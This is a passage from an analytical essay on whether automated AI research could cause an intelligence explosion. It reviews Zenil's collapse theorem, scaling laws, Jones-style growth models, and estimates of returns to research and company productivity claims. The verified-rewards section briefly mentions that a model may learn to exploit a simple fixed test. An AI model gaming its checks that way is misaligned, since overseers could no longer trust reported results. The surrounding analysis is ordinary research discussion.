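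Letting the share of real data fall towards zero isn't enough to cause collapse either. When each model's output is added to the earlier data in equal batches, the real share falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, yet the models don't collapse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Zenil's mixture includes only the latest model's output, while the accumulated data include every earlier model's. A system can therefore come to rely almost entirely on synthetic data without meeting the theorem's conditions.

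### Do verified rewards fall under the theorem?

In training with verified rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with tests. Reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. Zenil's conditions exclude this kind of training, because the reward comes from outside the model's distribution. He writes that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse", and he excludes systems with fixed rules or an unchanging external verifier.

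In a separate remark, however, Zenil extends the impossibility to any system whose ground truth lies outside a formal environment that a computer can run. He argues that a checker which is itself a learned model will collapse too, and that a model will learn to exploit a simple fixed test. Both can happen, but neither follows from his theorems. An imperfect checker can still be useful. In the earlier example, the checker approved 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers that pass three such checks raises accuracy from 40 to 84 per cent, if the checks make their mistakes independently.

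That proviso is the main difficulty. In a later version of the paper, Zenil reports tests of 26 language-model versions on simple sequences of digits. One component of their errors correlated more strongly between models of the same family (0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). He treats the result as exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that one model can independently check another from the same family.

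The later version also compares three loops on 48 artificial sequences, each following a hidden rule. Each loop starts with eight known bits and adds one more in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on later bits | Sequences recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the system is least certain | 100% | 100% |

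The closed loop did hardly better than guessing, although it stayed fully consistent with the evidence it had accepted. Zenil calls the outside source a verifier, but it supplies the right answer instead of grading an attempt. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of new data, and of choosing which data to collect, than for the value of verified rewards.

Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* responds to a blog post that presented the theorem as proof that AI cannot improve itself. The essay argues that nobody is building the closed loop in the theorem, because methods that work in practice rely on tests, proof checkers or other outside signals. This is a fair reply to the blog post, though researchers have also trained models on the models' own judgements.

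Zenil proposes adding "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system constructs explicit models, such as programs or equations, and tests their predictions. He allows that an ordinary neural network could do this by writing programs, running them and revising them when they fail. He also describes two recent frontier systems, Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models, though still limited. He therefore thinks developers have begun to add the missing ingredient in the title.

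Verified rewards can produce gains as long as there are new problems of suitable difficulty and checks that the model can't exploit. Zenil suggests that as a system gets better, keeping the checks independent may become harder than proposing improvements. That seems right for research with slow or ambiguous results, but it is less of an obstacle when a fixed test can show whether a new algorithm runs faster.

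### Are scaling laws laws of takeoff?

Scaling laws are empirical regularities that relate a model's prediction error, called its loss, to the resources used in training. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. A typical law for computing power C is

L(C) = L∞ + kC^(−0.05)

L∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is the reducible loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent of about 0.05 for computing power, though exponents vary with the data and how researchers fit the curve. With this exponent, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

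| Increase in computing power | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
| 1 billion times | 35% |

A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability, so these figures alone are not strong evidence of diminishing returns. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that makes a mistake in 10 per cent of steps almost never finishes. At 1 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If those steps are a tiny part of the training text, the average loss might hardly change as the system improves.

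Two systems with the same loss can also have different abilities, because the loss is an average over everything they predict. One might be better at spelling names and the other at algebra. Even a lower loss doesn't guarantee greater ability. In another of Zenil's experiments, which used toy sequences, a standard compression method had a loss of 0.81 on the next bit and recovered one of 48 hidden sequences exactly. A method that searched through explicit rules had nearly four times the loss but recovered 18.

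Reaching the lowest possible loss would require abilities that the people who wrote the training data may not have had. For example, some texts give the product of two large primes and then list the factors. The author could have started with the factors, but a model that predicts them from the product has to factor it. The law therefore doesn't imply that a model can't surpass the people who wrote its training data.

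Nor does a scaling law by itself contain a feedback loop. It gives the loss for a given amount of computing power, but not how quickly that amount will grow or what a better model contributes to its growth. To add a loop, let ability A be 1 divided by the reducible loss, so that A is proportional to C^0.05, and suppose that computing power grows at a speed proportional to A^m. Then

dC/dt ∝ C^(0.05m)

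Growth is singular if m is above 20. This threshold depends on the scale used to measure A, so its size alone doesn't show that it is out of reach. Doubling A takes about a million times the computing power, so with m = 20, doubling A also multiplies the speed by about a million, and growth is exponential. The scaling law gives the 0.05 but not m, which depends on how much research, investment and chip production speed up as systems become more capable.

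## Under what conditions do economic models of automated research accelerate?

Economists use elasticities to describe how strongly research, investment and chip production respond to better AI. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6, for example, one per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more discoveries. When one quantity varies as a power of another, the exponent is the elasticity, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply discoveries by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

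In the simplest economic models of automated research, progress accelerates if the elasticities of the chains that lead from better algorithms back to faster improvement add up to more than one. The elasticity of a chain is the product of the elasticities of its links. For example, if one per cent better algorithms make AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and one per cent more capable systems speed up research by 0.8 per cent, then one per cent better algorithms speed up research by 0.4 per cent. Economic models of automated research differ mainly in which chains they include.

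### Jones's equation with machine researchers

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of useful ideas, and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β is positive and determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 per cent. If their number stays the same, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 24 per cent.

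With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so growth fades. Steady exponential growth needs a workforce that keeps growing. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. In that case

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

This ratio, r, is the returns to research. In the example r is 1.5, so a workforce that grows by 2 per cent a year keeps A growing by 3 per cent a year. According to Ord, Jones suggested that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that the growing population kept technology advancing.

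AI offers a much faster way for technology to enlarge the research workforce. Let A now stand for computational efficiency (AI labour per chip), and let C be the computing power devoted to research. If machines do all the research, the workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is now 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β or, equivalently, when r is greater than 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 0.6 for a fixed human workforce and 1.2 for a machine workforce. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but the machine workforce grows with every improvement it makes.

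In this model, computing power (C) affects only the pace of progress. Doubling the number of chips makes progress 52 per cent faster at every level of A but leaves the exponent at 1.2, so a limit on computing power delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it.

This is Ord's labour explosion, in which the supply of research labour grows but the researchers' ability stays the same. The equation does not account for the possibility that a more capable AI researcher would immediately see an idea that a thousand times as many researchers of today's ability could never find.

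### What the returns to research leave out

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, historical growth rates show whether the loop explodes. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, r is above 1 and the loop explodes. This condition can be measured, unlike most of the conditions from logic and computability.

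However, the two growth rates give only the ratio λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ and β are both half as large, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year in each case. In the model, the singularity then comes after 7.7 years in the first case and after 14.9 in the second. The speed of a takeoff could therefore be very uncertain even with a good estimate of r.

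The historical evidence also comes from human research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that researchers have already found the easiest ideas, which would hinder machines just as much. The other is the "burden of knowledge", which means that people have to learn more and more to reach the frontier of a field. An AI that could absorb most of the existing literature might escape this burden. Estimates based on human researchers could then be too high for machines in the case of β, and too low in the case of r.

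### When machines do only part of the research

Setting L = CA assumes that research no longer needs people. Aghion and his colleagues examine what happens before that point, treating research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest one limits how much the others contribute. For example, running more experiments does little good if nobody has time to decide which are worth running.

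Suppose a project needs equal amounts of ten tasks, and machines take over nine of them at almost no cost. All the researchers can move to the tenth task, so the project runs about ten times as fast. But this speedup happens only once, so if no further automation follows, diminishing returns soon use up the gain and the long-run growth rate goes back to what it was.

Suppose instead that automation continues, with machines taking over half of the remaining human tasks every year. The share left to people falls to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, without ever reaching zero. The same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research grows exponentially, and so does A. This growth could be much faster than today's, but in the long run its rate does not rise.

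With full automation, Aghion and colleagues write the equation for ideas as

dA/dt = K·A^(1−β)

K is the stock of machines, which grows as people invest part of the economy's output, and output grows with A. They prove that A becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1. Since λ is 1 in this equation, this is again the condition that r is greater than 1.

The effect is milder if the production of goods is automated while people keep producing ideas at a steady exponential rate. Growth rates then rise without limit but remain finite at every date. In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek reach the related conclusion that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up this transformation but might not produce it alone.

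A singularity does not always require full automation. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, unlimited machines can make up for a fixed number of people. Let a be the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do, b their share of research tasks, and σ the elasticity of output to ideas. Growth is then singular if

σ/(1−a) × b/β > 1

If a, b and β are all one half, any σ above one half is enough for explosive growth. So a half-automated economy could grow explosively in this model, whereas with complementary tasks, even an economy whose automation stopped at 99 per cent would not. Aghion and colleagues consider complements the natural case, because with an elasticity of substitution above 1, ordinary investment would produce explosive growth without any automation. That argument is reasonable for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research, where nobody yet knows how well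 machines can replace human researchers.

### Tasks that are hard to improve

Full automation may not be enough either. Suppose a superintelligence raises productivity without limit in most tasks but can hardly improve the rest. If all the tasks are essential, the rest limit how much the economy can produce. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, whose speed has risen about 10¹¹-fold since the Second World War, with power stations, which have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. Economic growth has not accelerated despite the faster computers. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point with transistors. Someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. He still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth,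 with such "weak links" slowing the acceleration.

The comparison shows that enormous progress in one input can have little effect on output. It doesn't show that AI will have little effect, because people still did most tasks when past computers improved. The argument also applies more strongly to the whole economy than to AI research, where most work is digital. AI capabilities could therefore take off well before any comparable rise in economic output.

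Another objection from Aghion and colleagues concerns incentives. In one of their models, every innovation needs a step by machines and then a step by people, and each innovation makes the last one obsolete. If machines finish their step almost instantly, a new product loses its market as soon as it appears. Companies then have no reason to pay people for the second step, and innovation stops. This would be an obstacle for competing companies that still depend on human research, but not for a single developer that has automated every step.

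### Loops that reinforce one another

Research in one field often helps another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers test more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones model to a network of such sectors. Growth explodes in this model if technological feedback between sectors and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research, together overcome diminishing returns.

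Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to break the AI loop into separate links. Their A is the efficiency of algorithms, defined by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. The total elasticity is therefore

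(direct effect) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → research)

If these three elasticities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05, so progress accelerates. The Jones model with machine researchers is the special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the product of the other two elasticities is λ.

The total does not depend on the scale used for capability. Scoring capability by its square would double the first elasticity in the product and halve the second, leaving their product unchanged. This is an advantage over Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which could be true on one scale and false on another.

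While people still do part of the research, r above 1 is not sufficient. If the different research inputs combine into a single quantity of research effort, the condition becomes

r × (capability → research effort) × (algorithms → capability) > 1

Suppose r is 1.5, making AI one per cent more capable adds only half a per cent to research effort (a middle elasticity of 0.5), and the last elasticity is 1. The product is 0.75, so progress fades if outside inputs stay fixed. As AI takes over more of the work, the middle elasticity should rise, and the same r could then be enough for progress to accelerate. In the fully automated model with L = CA, the last two factors multiply to 1, so whether progress accelerates depends only on r.

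With several sectors, the elasticities form a matrix. The figures here are invented, and each gives the rise in a sector's speed of progress.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed of chip progress | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Neither sector accelerates alone, because the effects of software on software (0.4) and of chips on chips (0.7) are both below 1. But if software improves by 1 per cent and chips by 1.44 per cent, software progress speeds up by 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.44, or 1.12 per cent, and chip progress by 0.6 + 0.7 × 1.44, or 1.61 per cent. In each sector, the percentage rise in speed is about 1.12 times the percentage rise in level, so both growth rates go up. The number 1.12 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix multiplies this mix of improvements. Davidson and his co-authors show that such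 a network accelerates when its largest eigenvalue is above 1. If the elasticities in the example stayed constant, software and chips would both become infinite on the same date.

Acceleration here requires each sector to help the other. If better chips did not help software, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.7, no matter how much software helped chips. Halving both cross-effects, to 0.25 and 0.3, would reduce the original largest eigenvalue to 0.86. Studies that measure each sector separately could therefore find diminishing returns in both and miss that the whole system is accelerating.

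### Loops through money

More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can operate across the whole economy or within a single company, and that it is clearly already operating inside AI companies. The loop can work without better algorithms, because revenue can pay for larger training runs.

In their model, the strengths of the algorithm loop and the loops through money add together. If the algorithm loop has a strength of 0.6, larger training runs and more data contribute 0.3, and extra computing power for research contributes 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. With the algorithm loop alone, it would have faded. Including the loops through money makes acceleration easier to reach, but computing power is no longer an outside input, as it is in the software-only model, because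 the system's own earnings pay for it.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks automated in other sectors. It reached a singularity within six years. If the other assumptions hold, a singularity may therefore require little automation outside software. The six-year timing is less certain, because it relies on extrapolating recent trends a long way.

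The network condition also doesn't account for delays. A company can use a better model in research almost immediately, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build, so money might do more to prolong an acceleration than to start one. By Ord's theorem, if every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, the singularity cannot occur, though growth could still be very fast.

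### What can weaken the loop

The basic model treats all of C as computing power for running AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experiments, and the number of experiments is fixed. Labour's exponent λ then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the growth rate declines over time. If labour and experiments are complements, the limit is stricter, because no amount of labour can raise research effort above a ceiling set by the number of experiments.

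Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of A let the same chips run twice as many experiments, the exponent would go back to 1.2, provided those experiments were informative enough. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and might learn to do it better.

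A shortage of data would weaken a different link, the one from algorithms to capability. An algorithm that could learn twice as much from each example achieves little if there are no new examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention the opposing view that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the available data, in which case a shortage would matter less. AI research, where a system can test its own changes, is also better placed than fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect slower, noisier and more expensive feedback.

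Human judgement could become the scarce input if AI systems remain poor at choosing research problems, a skill that researchers call taste. In the example with ten tasks, this would limit the speed-up to about tenfold. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. This is consistent with the older model, in which automating half of the remaining human tasks each year gives exponential growth. Automating them faster, or automating all of them, would allow growth to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore more about how quickly AI will remove bottlenecks than about whether they exist today.

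Limits to parallel work are harder to remove. In Jones's equation, λ stays the same for any number of researchers, so going from one million to two million speeds up research by the same percentage as going from one to two. But some research steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a tenth of a project consists of such steps, a larger workforce can never make it more than ten times as fast. Epoch AI argues that such constraints could delay a singularity.

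Running each AI researcher faster would help more than adding researchers, because faster thinking also shortens steps that must be done one after another. Faster thinking would not shorten a training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding algorithms that need less training, but it is unclear how much either would help.

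### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how a growth spurt runs out. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let both start at 2, so that A is 1, and let AI improve only the second process.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
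|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| no limit | 2.00 | none |

At the start, each process accounts for half the cost, so making the second one free can at most double A. The last column gives the strength of the link from A₂ to A. As A₂ improves, this link weakens towards zero, so a loop that accelerates at first eventually stops accelerating.

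The size of the spurt depends on how much of the cost AI can remove. If the second process had accounted for 90 per cent of the cost, A could have risen tenfold. In a field where efficiency normally triples every year, that would be about two years of progress. If that progress arrived within a few months, the spurt would still count as an intelligence explosion.

A process can also be close to the limit of how far it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to test, as in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, where a proper test takes far more resources. An early acceleration would then be a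 poor guide to how long it lasts, because AI would have made the most easily tested improvements first.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The algorithm loop requires AI systems to be good at finding better algorithms, but not at medicine, management or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which have economic value. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate.

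Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain reaches them and how that share changes. Suppose the total elasticity of the algorithm loop is 1.1, so that efficiency accelerates, but each one per cent gain in efficiency also reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to algorithms by 0.2 per cent. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down even as efficiency accelerates. This could happen if broad capabilities depended on data that better algorithms can't replace.

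Chalmers similarly allowed that a capacity could amplify itself without improving the capacities people care about. In practice the boundary is less sharp than in the model. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would plausibly extend to tasks where answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to others. For instance, an AI system that became much better at finding algorithms might find one that learns practical skills from far less data.

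## Do the measured values meet those conditions?

In the economic models, whether progress accelerates by itself depends on two numbers that have to be measured. Until machines do all the research, the strength of the whole algorithm loop has to be above 1, and after that the returns to research, r, have to be above 1. The loop could therefore be too weak to accelerate by itself now and still do so after full automation.

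### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI research, and measured research labour by counting the different authors who had published papers in each subfield. Their three central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1.

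The 90 per cent credible intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes fading progress. The three estimates share a method, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

Measuring research effort by counting a subfield's authors may make the estimate of r wrong. Suppose algorithms in a subfield become three times as efficient every year while the number of authors doubles. Then r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. But if much of the progress came from a neighbouring field, and the full workforce quadrupled every year, r is only about 0.8. A different choice of which researchers to count could also raise the estimate.

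Chan and colleagues point out another bias, which makes r look too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some improvements are useful only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have needed more chips, which a software-only explosion would not have. Estimates of r can also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting heads ignores gains in ability.

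Forethought had similarly concluded in March 2025 that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. But Cunningham and colleagues put r at only about 1, and they count experimental computing power as well as people in research effort, which makes the disagreement wider than the difference in r. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If pay is a similar share of research spending, and companies divide their spending efficiently, extra labour alone would have returns of about a third. Progress would then slow even with a fully automated workforce if the number of experiments stayed fixed.

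### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate how quickly research would accelerate after full automation.

1. The percentage growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of A therefore raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
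3. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), which is about 17 months.

By the end of the 17 months, what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks. Most of the speedup comes late, so the whole period contains only 8.5 doublings, which would take 38 months at today's pace. The equation goes to infinity after 19 months, so it must fail soon after the point where Chan and colleagues stop.

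The calculation assumes that:

- machines already do all the research, so the 17 months start then and not now;
- λ and β keep their values while A rises about 360-fold;
- neither computing power nor data holds progress back;
- the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable when better software yields more capable systems instead of more copies;
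- research starts at today's pace.

The last assumption looks cautious. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. If systems had expert ability and cost no more to run than today's, they could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

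But the equation gives an implausible result for that workforce. With λ = 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make discoveries 16,000 times as fast. A value above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, whereas Jones's λ is at most 1. It seems more likely that the fit attributes the chips' contribution to the researchers. Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

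The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 37 months when λ is 0.6. Even 37 months would be very fast. If r is below 1, the speed-up never happens, and two of the three intervals for r include values below 1.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

A fixed stock of chips might hold back even an enormous workforce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, looked at how leading AI companies combined researchers and computing power as the relative prices of the two changed. Labour and computing power appear to be substitutes in one of their two specifications and complements in the other.

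The same history can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company then uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. A tenfold change in relative price has caused a hundredfold (10²) change in the ratio of computing to researchers, so the elasticity of substitution is 2, and the two inputs are close substitutes.

Now suppose that an experiment is informative only if it is a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs, and that those runs have grown 100-fold. Each researcher still runs as many experiments as before, although an experiment now costs ten times as much relative to a researcher. The company has not substituted researchers for the more expensive experiments at all, so the elasticity is zero.

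The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of experiments near the frontier. If they need the experiments, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is not possible, according to Chan and colleagues. Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle by themselves, because they make experiments and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion.

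Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's own findings inconclusive. The paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. The experiment would be expensive. The survey would be cheap, but managers have no experience of a workforce that grows a thousandfold while using the same chips.

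### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the present loop meets their condition that three factors multiply to more than 1: r, the elasticity of research effort to capability, and the elasticity of capability to algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In the 15 September 2026 version of their paper, r is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. The elasticity of capability to algorithms is 6.5. They base this on existing models, where doubling the computing power used in training goes with about 4.5 more points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

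With these values, the middle factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

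All the inputs are rough. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for the main phase of training, and Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that would change the threshold a lot.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (value used) | 1.00 | 15% |
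| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. Growth in research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this computing out because nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending it makes up. Counting it would lower r, unless algorithms had also begun to improve faster.

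The value of 6.5 may be too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware. It comes from models trained with different amounts of computing power, and some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, later improvements might add fewer points. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because computing power was growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

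The productivity figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The engineers were also answering questions about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Writing code four times as fast also does not quadruple a researcher's output. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a productivity gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

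The paper also outlines a way to estimate the middle factor without surveys. If companies divide their spending efficiently, it equals γ times S, where S is the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers and γ compares a gain in their ability with a gain in their number. Older data put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, S would have to exceed one half to reach the threshold. At 0.15, the loop would fall just short even if all research spending went to running AI researchers. S is unknown but probably still small, so this method suggests that the loop is further below the threshold than the 9 per cent figure suggests.

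### Why the loop may be strengthening

The 9 per cent figure is an average over all 16 points, and the recent gain could be larger. For example, productivity could have risen by 25 per cent over the first eight points and then multiplied by 3.2 over the last eight. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the later points would have added 15.6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of pattern because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

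Chan and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test of how well models choose the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made a better choice than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run. If that run is typical, spending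 more on today's agents quickly stops helping, although a better model might start finding improvements again.

### Naam's gap of five to ten times

Fifteen per cent is less than twice nine per cent, so on this calibration the loop falls short by a factor of about 1.8. In a September 2026 guest post, Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

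He gives much more weight to how AI performs at actual research. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, completed 86 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing 80 per cent success on tasks of about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent success on tasks that take people three hours.

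Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different. The flat trend could also hide an improvement, because staff may give better models harder work. But the comparison is still a good reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into research productivity, which using the index requires.

The productivity figure alone could account for much of the difference between the two estimates. If the survey gains of 1.4 to 2 times replace the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the shortfall grows from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of between 3.5 and 7, which overlaps Naam's range. The answer then depends less on the theory than on whether engineers at AI companies are right about how much AI helps them.

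Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes another sceptical estimate, by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find whenever β is positive. Ho and Whitfill's average β is 1.01, but their r is still above 1 because their λ is larger than their β.

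### What the companies say about themselves

The best-known figures on automated research come from the companies that sell the systems. None of these figures is an elasticity, so it matters how each one is defined.

- Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This is a share of code, and code is only part of research.
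- Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. People still supervised this work. Naam notes that the same chart has AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of tasks, but completing none fully autonomously.
- According to Anthropic, its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines are not necessarily more progress.
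- OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says the same of almost all work that involves writing code. These statements are about use, not benefit.

Converting the share of work that is automated into a speed-up requires further assumptions. If machines did 26 per cent of the necessary work and left the rest unchanged, research would run at most 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also speeds up the other 74 per cent, but the share doesn't measure by how much. Chan and colleagues add that success on benchmarks may not carry over to real work, and that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

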